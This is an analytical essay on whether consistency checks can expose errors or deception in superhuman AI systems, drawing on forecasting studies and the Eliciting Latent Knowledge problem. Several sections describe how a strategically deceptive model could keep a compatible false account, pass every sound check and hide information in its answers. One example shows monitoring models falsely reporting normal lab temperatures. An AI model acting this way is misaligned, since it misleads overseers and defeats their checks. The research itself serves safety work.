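The checker can be stricter if it also believes that the closure has no bearing on whether the link holds. In that case, output falls in at least a fraction $q$ of the cases where the steelworks closes, so $F(B)$ must be at least $0.6q$. A forecast of 0.3 breaks this rule once $q$ exceeds 0.5. But this extra assumption can easily be wrong. For example, the owners may be more willing to close the steelworks if they know other plants can replace it.

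A violation also proves less than it did before, because it shows only that the forecasts conflict with the checker's own estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. A superhuman forecaster might know about an idle plant that could reopen within weeks, and so have good reason to doubt the link. Ritter and colleagues, who looked for contradictions in text, likewise attached probabilities to their program's conclusions because knowledge of the world is often uncertain.

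### Two endings in chess

Missing facts can hide real contradictions in chess too. In some positions with a king and two knights against a king and a pawn, the side with the knights can force checkmate, but the longest wins take 115 moves against the best defence. This ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose an engine scores one of these positions as a draw, and separately scores the position that best play reaches a hundred moves later as a win. The scores contradict each other, because best play by both sides doesn't change a position's value. But no human could see the hundred moves that connect the two positions.

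Players struggle even with shorter wins in this ending. In a rapid game in 2000 between two of the best players in the world, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had the pawn against Veselin Topalov's knights, and the ending began as a draw. Karpov made a losing mistake, Topalov made one that allowed Karpov to draw, and Karpov made another and lost. Each mistake changed the true value of the position.

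The recommended-move check, which compares an engine's scores before and after its preferred move, might also miss the contradiction. A 115-move win consists of 229 single moves, so the engine's score can go from a draw to a win by rising only 0.0044 with each one. According to Fluri and colleagues, a good engine's score normally drifts by about $1/N$ per move when $N$ single moves remain. With 229 moves left, that is also 0.0044, so the contradiction could look like normal drift.

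The checker wouldn't need a consistency check for this ending, because computers have worked out the true value of every position with up to seven pieces and it could look up the answer. Positions with more pieces may have equally long forced lines that nobody has found.

A related ending shows how a checker can raise a false alarm. Two knights can't force checkmate against a bare king, so the game is a draw with sensible defence. If the defender also has a pawn, however, the defender can lose even with the best play. A checker who believes that extra material never hurts would see a contradiction if an engine scored the first position as a draw and the second as a loss for the defender, although both scores can be right.

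The explanation is stalemate. To trap the lone king, the knights have to take away all its squares, but if it isn't in check then and the defender has no other move, the game is drawn. A pawn gives the defender another move, which prevents stalemate and gives the attacker time to bring up the second knight. In one textbook line, the defender has to advance the pawn, which becomes a queen, and is checkmated on the next move.

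The proof that ignorance can only lower the arbitrage score assumes that everything the checker believes is true, so it doesn't cover this mistake. A false belief such as "extra material never hurts" makes the checker rule out outcomes that are possible, which can raise the score of a forecaster who has done nothing wrong.

Even a checker who has studied the knights' winning method can go wrong in this way. In one position, the attacker needs 86 moves to win, and the pawn has to stay where it is for the first 84. An engine that applies the fifty-move rule correctly scores this as a draw. But if the position from sixty moves later is set up as a new game, with the count back at zero, the engine correctly scores it as a win. A checker who knew the winning line but forgot about the count would report a contradiction.

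### Early research on contradictions in text

De Marneffe and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2008 with a program they had built to find contradictions in text. They tested it on sentence pairs from a competition in textual inference. In the pairs they used for development, 22 of the 80 contradictions depended on knowledge of the world. According to the first sentence of one pair, Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first branches outside the United States, was founded in 1989. According to the second, Microsoft itself was established in 1989. To see the contradiction, the reader has to know that companies don't usually open foreign branches in the year they are founded.

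The program found 4 of these 22 contradictions, but 5 of the 7 that depended on a negation such as "not". On separate test pairs, it found 1 of 12 that needed world knowledge and 3 of 5 that involved negation. The samples are too small for precise comparisons, but the gap is large in both sets.

De Marneffe and colleagues also come close to claiming that the missed contradictions matter most. They put contradictions that need world knowledge in a harder class, along with those that depend on subtle differences in wording and sentence structure, and say that this class has to be tackled to find "many of the most interesting examples". But in their collection of contradictions from news reports and similar sources, negations, opposites and mismatched numbers made up over half of the cases, and they thought a program that handled only these might already be useful.

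Ritter and colleagues had more trouble with false alarms. Their program, AuContraire, looked for relations that allow only one answer, such as a person's birthplace, and collected sentences that gave different answers. They checked 8,844 of the resulting pairs by hand and found that only 110, or 1.2%, were real contradictions. The program then used information about names, places and synonyms to separate these from the rest. At its best balance between missed contradictions and false alarms, it found 29% of the real contradictions, and 48% of the pairs it flagged were real.

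Nearly all of the program's false alarms came from missing background information. In 49% of them, one name referred to several people or things. In another 34%, the program lacked the fact that one thing was part of another, as with Salzburg and Austria, and in 14% it failed to match two synonyms. Its list of places contained only 41% of the locations in the data. A program can avoid such false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it misses more of the real contradictions.

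Both programs are much older than today's language models, which have learned much of this knowledge from their training text, so the programs' success rates are only of historical interest. But the models that Yang and colleagues tested still had difficulty with conflicts in a chain of reasoning, and a superhuman system could rely on facts that aren't in any training text.

### Asking the model about the link

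A checker who doesn't know whether two outputs are linked can ask the model. In the steel example, it could ask how likely output is to fall below 5 million tonnes if the steelworks closes. Several of Paleka and colleagues' checks use conditional questions like this one. One of their rules is

$$F(A)\,F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B).$$

Since "$A$ and $B$" can't be more probable than $B$ alone, forecasts of 0.6 for $A$ and 0.3 for $B$ require the probability of $B$ given $A$ to be at most $0.3/0.6$, or 50%. An honest forecaster that knows the capacity of the other plants will put it close to 100%, so the checker catches the contradiction without learning anything about steel. If the answer is 95%, the arbitrage score for the three forecasts is about 0.077, well above the failure threshold. The score follows Paleka and colleagues' convention that a bet on the conditional question neither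 gains nor loses money if the steelworks stays open.

This is a serious reply to the pessimistic view because it works in many cases where only the model has the linking fact. Paleka and colleagues ask each question separately, so a forecaster asked about national steel output may not take that steelworks into account. The conditional question makes it take both into account together. In their experiments, results on questions of this kind were also among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy.

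The checker can then ask the model for its reason. If the model mentions the capacity of the other plants, the checker can look up the figure and use it to test other forecasts about the industry. Fluri and colleagues mention that less clear-cut inconsistencies could be found through cross-examination, in which an examiner asks a model several rounds of follow-up questions. They leave automating this method and extending it to superhuman models to future work.

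The checker has to choose which questions to ask, since a thousand forecasts make 499,500 pairs. Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant the questions in 2,000 possible combinations were to each other, and used the top 200 for each check. They wanted to avoid strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. At least one odd combination still got through, since a published example asks about the space industry's revenue if the Democrats win the House of Representatives. This filter is sensible for testing current forecasters, but if a superhuman system had discovered a real link between two distant subjects, a question about that link would probably get a low rating and be discarded.

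Asking also doesn't help if both the checker and the model lack the linking fact. An honest forecaster that has no information about the other plants might give a 45% chance that output falls if the steelworks closes. This fits its other two forecasts, so the checker will accept all three. A dishonest forecaster that has the capacity figure could give the same answer.

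## The view that a deceptive model can stay consistent with all its checker knows

The dishonest steel forecaster has the capacity figure but still gives only a 45% chance that output will fall if the steelworks closes. It is strategically deceptive, meaning that it gives answers it believes are false in order to make its checker believe them. On the most pessimistic view of consistency checks, a capable enough model of this kind could pass every check its checker can run.

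The model would need a compatible false account, meaning a set of answers, some false, that would all be true in some situation the checker cannot rule out. Lewis's story about Pierre, in which Bristol has become a beautiful city called Londres, has the same structure. Pierre believes his account because he lacks a fact, but a deceptive model would know the fact and give a false account anyway.

### Why a sound check must accept the account

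The last section used $\Omega$ for the set of outcomes that the checker thinks possible. Now let each member $\omega$ of $\Omega$ be a complete situation, with a true answer $y_i(\omega)$ to every question $x_i$ that the checker might ask. Suppose the model's answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are all true in some situation $\omega^*$ in $\Omega$, though not in the real one. Then no check that the checker knows to be sound can reject them:

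1. A sound check never rejects answers that are all right. The checker can't tell which situation in $\Omega$ is the real one, so it knows that a check is sound only if the check would be sound in all of them.
2. In $\omega^*$ the answers are all right, so the check would accept them there.
3. The check has nothing to work with except the questions, the answers and the checker's knowledge. These are the same in reality as in $\omega^*$, so the check accepts the answers in reality too.

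In the notation of Fluri and colleagues, the checker knows that the relation $Q$ holds among the true answers in every situation in $\Omega$. So $Q$ also holds among the model's answers, which are $y_1(\omega^*), \dots, y_n(\omega^*)$.

A model that always answers as if the situation $\omega^*$ were real will pass no matter how many follow-up questions the checker asks, or in what order, because $\omega^*$ contains an answer to every question.

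Suppose the model gives a particular false answer. If that answer is true in some situation in $\Omega$, the model can fit all its other answers to that situation and pass. If it is true in none of them, the checker's knowledge already refutes it, with no need for a second answer. Consistency checks were meant for cases where nobody can grade the answers, but against a model that will lie in any of its answers to stay consistent, comparing answers in principle adds nothing to grading them one at a time.

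Forecasts need one more step, because a probability isn't true or false in a single situation. Suppose the forecaster takes all its numbers from one probability distribution over $\Omega$. A bettor who moves the price of an event from $F$ to $p$ then has, under that distribution, an expected profit of

$$F\ln\frac{p}{F} + (1-F)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-F} \;\le\; (p - F) + (F - p) = 0,$$

because $\ln x \le x - 1$. The same holds for the sum over all the bets. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected profit, so the forecaster gets a perfect arbitrage score of 0.

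The deceptive steel forecaster could assign 27% to a closure with a fall in output, 33% to a closure without one, 3% to a fall without a closure, and 37% to neither. These probabilities produce its forecasts of 60% for a closure, 30% for a fall in output, and 45% for a fall if the steelworks closes. Only the capacity figure rules out a closure without a fall in output.

### What the argument assumes

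A deceptive model has to know what its checker knows, or at least not underestimate it. If the forecaster wrongly assumes that nobody has looked up the capacity of the other plants, the checker can see that its account is inconsistent. Overestimating the checker is safer but rules out more lies, and a model that assumed its checker knew every fact could only tell the truth.

The model also has to find a suitable account and keep to it, perhaps over thousands of questions in separate conversations, even after the checker learns something new. In the laboratory example, measuring how much heat the species can survive would remove $\omega^*$ from $\Omega$ and expose a lie in the old reports. The proof assumes the model can do all this and doesn't show how hard it would be in practice.

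Some lies can't be made consistent with what the checker knows. The rules of chess settle whether a position is lost, so an engine that lied about its scores would escape detection only if the checker didn't look where they conflict. Similarly, if the enrolment list makes a four-day timetable for the university exams impossible, a model that claims one is possible can only produce timetables with clashes that a clerk can find. In such cases further answers help a great deal, because they do part of the reasoning that the checker couldn't do alone. The argument applies fully only to facts that someone has to observe, such as the capacity of a steel plant.

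A checker that gave up soundness and rejected any far-fetched account would catch some false accounts that are consistent with everything it knows. But it would also reject true ones, which could be a serious drawback with a superhuman system, because people consult it partly for true answers that sound far-fetched to them.

### Two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the best-known work on this problem, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't see the facts. They don't start by assuming that the model is deceptive.

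Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls equipment too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video also looks good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. For the predictor to predict such a video correctly, its internal state must in some sense represent the tampering. They therefore want to add a reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

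Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If the thief leaves no visible trace, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

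People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so they score equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

Better training data doesn't remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person plan the tampering and label the result, so that the labels reflect more than an onlooker could see. They also consider letting AI assistants teach people new science first, and they generously assume that methods such as debate between AI systems work as hoped. But training could produce a reporter that reasons as well as possible, but only from the improved human understanding. It would miss tampering that relies on, for example, a fact about transistors that no human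 has discovered.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which it fails. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

The human simulator is more vulnerable to consistency checks than the deceptive model in the proof. Its answers about any one video may describe a situation that a human can't rule out. But it treats each video separately, and the proof requires a single account of how the world works that makes all the answers true together. Comparing its answers about different videos might therefore expose it.

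### Comparing answers about different videos

Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for inconsistencies between its answers. Suppose two plans and their videos are almost the same, but tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only where a human could spot it looks suspicious.

Their more detailed example shows how a check could work even though the checker lacks the linking fact. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across all plans, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and tampering makes the diamond look safe another 1% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access a particular place in the computer's memory. These accesses help to corrupt the camera, so tampering occurs in 49% of such plans. A human can see the accesses but does not know that they matter.

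The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these videos, while the human would have expected 2%. The human simulator explains each safe-looking diamond as a human would, and a human would consider a stopped robber and a corrupted camera equally likely. So it reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas two unrelated events with these frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is the rate expected by chance.

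A checker could penalise reporters whose answers show the first pattern, without learning what the memory accesses do. This improves on checks that need the link, but it isn't sound. The vault's defences and the tampering might exclude each other for a reason the checker doesn't know, and then an honest reporter would show the same pattern.

The counterexample is a reporter that starts from what a human would believe and then adjusts its answers to pass whatever consistency checks a human can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. They think choosing among consistent stories also requires preferring certain kinds of explanation, such as simple models that have worked in the past. Their argument is close to the proof above, but they offer it as a rough argument, not a theorem. They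 also think the cheating might take less computation than honest translation, but call that part of the argument "very far from watertight".

One possible reason for hope comes from the theory of computation. When a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover, the prover can work out the most convincing thing to say. When the verifier questions two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the other has been asked, and they generally can't work out a consistent false story even in exponential time. Honesty is then the best policy for a much wider class of problems than with one prover. But these are mathematical problems, whose answers follow from information the verifier already has. As in chess, a false claim about them is false in every possible situation. The result therefore doesn't help a verifier who is missing an observation.

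### Rewarding answers that change

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several of the proposals try to exploit the human simulator's dependence on what the camera shows.

One group of entrants started from pairs of worlds that produce identical videos, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the direct translator distinguishes them. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by measuring how much the answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

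The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed, the starting number that determines what a random-number generator produces. The reporter works out which worlds a human would consider possible given the video, and how probable they would think each one is. It then uses the seed to pick one of these worlds and answers every question as if that world were real. If a human would see a 2% chance of undetected theft, the reporter describes a theft for about 2% of internal states.

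The model's answers now vary between worlds that look identical on camera, so it earns the reward. But the variation has nothing to do with what happened to the diamond, and the model may report a theft when the diamond is safe, or the reverse.

Adding a consistency check doesn't help, because each set of answers describes one complete world that fits everything the human has seen. If the reporter picks the wrong world, its answers are false but still consistent with each other and with what the human has seen. Asking the same question again doesn't help either, since the same internal state leads to the same world. The reward measures whether the answers depend on the predictor's information, but the checker needs to know whether they depend on it in the right way.

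Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter only if a second AI system found its answers useful for some task. A reporter could satisfy this too, by encoding information in its answers to questions that humans can't settle. Many entrants tried to prevent this with consistency constraints that would stop the reporter from making up each answer independently. The Alignment Research Center replied that even under such constraints, observations leave many facts open, including whether any tampering is taking place. It admitted that this counterexample needs the extra pessimistic assumption that a reporter can efficiently hide information in its choice of which possible world to describe. It gave these proposals prizes.

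Sam Marks, another prize winner, proposed requiring answers to change gradually. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts, then suddenly reports it safe on the tenth. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts.

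To apply this check, someone has to know that the ninth and tenth worlds are nearly the same. Comparing the predictor's internal states is the obvious way to establish this linking fact, but it can fail because close states can describe very different worlds. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then change more than a dishonest reporter's.

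### Using consistency during training

Two appendices of the 2021 report use consistency for more than comparing outputs. Christiano and colleagues found these approaches more promising than the ideas in the main text. They describe difficulties with both but no clear counterexample to either.

The appendix on compression addresses the problem that training that prefers simple reporters could favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The human simulator needs only a description of how humans think, while the direct translator needs a description of how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor. The translator's description could be far longer if the predictor is very large.

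The proposed remedy is to specify only part of the translator and use consistency to determine the rest. Suppose the predictor represents everything in terms of quarks. The specification could include the facts that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, without defining which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A search would then look for something in the predictor that fits these facts. If the result also agrees with everything else humans know about diamonds, that is evidence for the translation. The specification stays short because a few facts are enough to identify diamonds.

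A human simulator also fits what humans know about diamonds. The search will return the simulator unless the description excludes it, and it isn't clear that any simple description can.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, reports many problems in the proposal that this appendix generalises. That proposal also favours models with short descriptions, but a description can leave out any details that follow from a condition built into the model. The intended condition is that honest answers agree with predictions of what a human would say, which should shorten the honest model's description.

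However, a consistency condition meant to favour honesty can end up helping a dishonest model. Such a model can instead require its picture of the world to be free of contradictions, which shortens the description of that picture, and then go on predicting what humans would say. An honest model could impose both conditions, but they may overlap so much that the second shortens the description too little. In a revised version of the proposal, the answers have to agree only on questions that the human should be able to understand. A model can meet this condition trivially by representing a human who understands nothing, a problem the post calls "basically fatal" to that version.

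According to the appendix on reasons for consistency, two reporters can be equally consistent for different reasons. Two witnesses may agree because both saw the accident, or because one read the other's statement. Similarly, the direct translator is consistent because the predictor's structure reflects how the world behaves. For example, something in the predictor may connect the diamond's position at one minute with its position at the next. The human simulator is consistent because it searches for an explanation that a human would find consistent.

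If training could identify the reason for a reporter's consistency, it could prefer some reasons to others. Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways of doing this:

- Prefer the simplest reason, in the hope that the human simulator's is more roundabout.
- Prefer reasons that lie in the predictor over reasons that lie in the reporter.
- Ask how much more likely one would be to find this reason if the reporter were translating correctly than if it were an arbitrary reporter.

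The proof about compatible false accounts concerns checks that see only outputs, so it doesn't cover this approach. But nobody has a good definition of a "reason" in this context. Christiano and colleagues say this is probably the approach that excites them most, but admit that it is vague.

### A theorem about training

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised part of this problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions, and some are the rewards that the model is trained to maximise.

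In one of their examples, a model judges whether code is correct. Let $Y$ be the truth, $D$ the model's answer and $E$ the best guess of the human engineer who evaluates that answer. The model gets a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. During training, the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right, so $E = Y$. Later, the model judges code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss.

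An agent is honest, by their definition, if it always gives the answer that is most probable according to its own beliefs. It is an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator believes, like the human simulator. It is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest expected reward under each of them. The main theorem then runs as follows:

Suppose the evaluator's best guesses determine the reward, and the evaluator makes some mistakes, but only outside the training conditions. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

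The proof compares two goals: giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. During training, the same behaviour is best for both, so an agent that pursues the second goal is robustly capable there. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce such an agent. The two goals require different answers once the evaluator starts making mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their theorem assumes indifference, which makes the conclusion not very surprising, and the main task is to show that the evaluation simulator is among the agents that training can't distinguish. The theorem leaves open strategies that aren't indifferent, such as those that examine a model's internals or favour some kinds of model over others. Christiano and colleagues spent much of their report looking for such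 strategies, and in 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of honesty. In Friedl and colleagues' summary, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one. This result is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest agent 999,999 times in a million, and with one that never does. It therefore gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest agent is, let alone a strategically deceptive one. Estimating that would require knowing which of the equally rewarded agents real training tends to produce.

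A companion theorem makes the stronger assumption that the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. It concludes that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest. For example, if the engineer regularly approves code with a certain fault, a capable model will get more reward by approving it too. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward. Researchers have also studied experimentally how models learn an evaluator's errors.

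Both theorems assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between quarks and diamonds. They also treat an answer as a single best guess, so an honest agent can contradict itself. Suppose exactly one of three modules in a program contains a bug, and an honest agent thinks each is equally likely. Asked about each module separately, it will answer that the bug is not there. A sound check will detect that these answers can't all be right. A deceptive agent that knows the bug is in module 3 can say that it is in module 2 and not in the other two, and pass. The honest agent could avoid the contradiction by reporting a probability of one third for each module.

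### Concealment and habit

The human simulator and the evaluation simulator give false answers, but neither has to be strategically deceptive. For example, two models monitoring a laboratory might both report a steady 36°C when their sensors show that a culture overheated during the night. One learned in training to report normal temperatures because supervisors approve of them. The other reports them to make the supervisor believe that nothing went wrong, perhaps so that an experiment can continue. Their reports and their answers to every follow-up question can be identical. A consistency check uses only the outputs, so it can't distinguish the two models, and the proof applies equally to both.

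The models' reactions to new information may not distinguish them either. If the supervisor installs a second thermometer, the strategic model has a reason to start reporting accurately. But a model that has learned to give whatever answers its supervisor will accept may do the same, because the supervisor will now accept only accurate reports.

The difference affects what developers should do. If the first model learned its habit because supervisors approved false reports, a reliable second thermometer during training would have removed the reward for it, but wouldn't have guaranteed honesty, according to the main theorem of Friedl and colleagues. The strategic model could report accurately throughout that training and return to false reports when it expected nobody to check. Christiano and colleagues still expect the same techniques to help with both problems, because in each case developers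 need a training method that favors an honest model over a dishonest one that scores just as well.

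## Does passing the known checks predict passing the unknown ones?

A checker can only run the checks it knows how to write. Whether a system's passing them tells the checker anything about other contradictions depends on why the system passes. If all the system's answers come from one coherent picture of the world, it should also pass checks based on linking facts that it has and its checker lacks, so the known checks can stand in for the unknown ones. If it has instead learned to pass each kind of check separately, as a pupil can practise last year's exam questions without learning the subject, even a long record of passes is poor evidence about other kinds of contradiction. The optimistic view of simple rules requires something like the first case, and the pessimistic view assumes something like the second.

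Researchers can study this by making a system more consistent on some checks and then measuring its consistency on withheld checks, which they didn't train or adjust it to pass. The most direct experiments of this kind used language models that forecast events.

### Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that were years away, and ran four checks on the answers. The negation check compared the forecasts for a question and its opposite, such as whether women will or will not hold over half of the US Senate seats in 2035. The paraphrasing check compared forecasts for several wordings of one question. The monotonicity check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The fourth check tested whether the forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule.

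They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. On the negation check, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The table shows how often strong violations occurred. The last column comes from a second experiment with a new prompt.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
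| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt told the model to write down the opposite question first, then answer both together. Whichever of the two questions it received, it would reason about the same pair, so its answers should match. This worked for negation, where strong violations fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. But they rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions on paraphrasing, and from 30 to 35 of 51 on Bayes' rule.

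The increases are small enough to be chance, and Fluri and colleagues treat the result for Bayes' rule as no real change. They call the experiment "a small bit of evidence" that improving one check needn't improve the others. However, the same prompt cut GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations of Bayes' rule to 51.0%. A different prompt told the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering, but it didn't clearly help even with paraphrasing.

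They also suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing errors as models improve, because GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule. But their measure is stricter for Bayes' rule than for negation. It takes the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as strong. This probably explains part of the gap between 10.9% and 58.8%.

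### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2024, using the arbitrage score to measure violations. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that language models had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were known by September 2024, so the researchers could also measure accuracy.

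They then had GPT-4o turn the questions into related sets. For example, given two questions, it could write a third asking whether both events would happen and a fourth asking whether at least one would. Another call to a language model rejected faulty sets, such as those in which the second question wasn't a true opposite of the first.

In nearly all of the ten checks, the wording of the questions shows how they are linked. Anyone can see that an event described as "both of the following" is no more likely than either of the two events alone, whatever the events are. Only the consequence check, in which one event implies another, can depend on a fact about the world.

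The researchers tested fifteen forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview. Some answered immediately and others reasoned first. Nearly all answered 5,000 sets of questions. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They excluded forecasters that scored above 0.25 from the analysis.

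The next table lists the ten rules, where $F$ is the forecast and $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are events. The last two columns show the correlation between forecasters' average violation of each rule and their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate, and a correlation near 0 means violations did not predict accuracy.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
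|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\text{not } P) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if they mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \text{ or } Q) + F(P \text{ and } Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $F(P \text{ and } Q)$ is at most the smaller of $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$, and at least $F(P) + F(Q) - 1$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
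| Or | $F(P \text{ or } Q)$ is at least the larger of $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $F(P \text{ or } Q) = F(P) + F(Q \text{ but not } P)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \text{ and } Q)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P)\,F(R \mid P \text{ and } Q) = F(P \text{ and } Q \text{ and } R)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \text{not } Q)\,(1 - F(Q))$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
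| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions. Negation did fairly well on one set, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the other. Some results also depend on how one measures a violation. The expected-evidence correlation on website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77 under Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which is based on how much random error a reasonable forecaster would make.

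They warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure that future ones will follow the same trends, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. For comparison, the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together therefore predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an exam that contains no forecasting, though the conditional check predicted it far better than either.

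These correlations concern accuracy, and a checker who worries about unknown contradictions wants to know whether one check predicts another. Paleka and colleagues don't report that, but their figures limit what the answer can be. If two checks have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the Brier score, the correlation $r$ between the checks must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

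For the negation and conditional checks, this puts $r$ between 0.24 and 0.87 on the website questions, but no higher than 0.40 on the news questions. The forecasters' results on the negation check therefore predict little about their results on the conditional check, at least for news events.

Individual models show the same pattern. On the news questions, o1-mini failed the negation check more often than gpt-4o-mini (52% against 43%) but failed the double conditional check much less often (54% against 85%).

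Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these failure rates can't be used to estimate how often current forecasters fail. The study also left out the best specialised forecasting system of its time, which depended on a news service that was no longer available. But newer systems can take the same kind of test before anyone knows the outcomes, and the researchers published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028 for this purpose.

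### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check. Its forecasts for $P$ and for $Q$ given $P$ multiply to 0.25, but its forecast that $P$ and $Q$ both happen is 0.5. The arbitrage score is about 0.069, almost seven times the failure threshold.

It passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the But, Conditional and Double Conditional checks. These three best predicted accuracy on the news questions. This may be a coincidence, since there were so few forecasters, but it would make sense if hedging towards 50% helps a poor forecaster on the other seven.

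Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That seems right, but a consistent model can contain no information about the world. For example, a forecaster could treat every basic event as a separate coin toss and calculate the combinations correctly. It would give 50% to each event, 25% to any two of them happening together and 75% to at least one of the two. This forecaster would pass all ten checks, including the consequence check, which it passes because it gives an event and its consequence the same 50%.

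In the earlier steel example, output must fall if the steelworks closes. The coin-tossing forecaster nevertheless gives a 25% chance that the steelworks will close and output will stay up. Anyone who has the capacity figure can see that the right answer is 0%, but the 25% breaks no rule of probability. So a forecaster with a perfect record on logical checks could still fail every check that depends on a linking fact.

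But this forecaster doesn't know the linking fact. The worrying case is a system that knows it and contradicts itself anyway. It would take experiments to find out whether passing the known checks makes that less likely.

### Repairing some checks and measuring the others

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects another forecaster's answers so that they fit together. To forecast a question with the negation check, it goes through these steps:

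1. It writes the opposite question.
2. It asks the original forecaster both questions. Suppose the answers are 50% for the event and 60% against it.
3. It finds the prices a bettor would choose to guarantee the largest profit against these forecasts. Here they are about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%.
4. It returns 45% as its forecast.

The new forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the original forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program combines the first two forecasts into about 55% for the question and the last two into about 65% for the first paraphrase, so the results still differ. The researchers therefore applied the program to its own output up to four times. They proved that the violations shrink to zero if the forecasts converge as the process repeats, but they couldn't show in general that the forecasts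 do converge.

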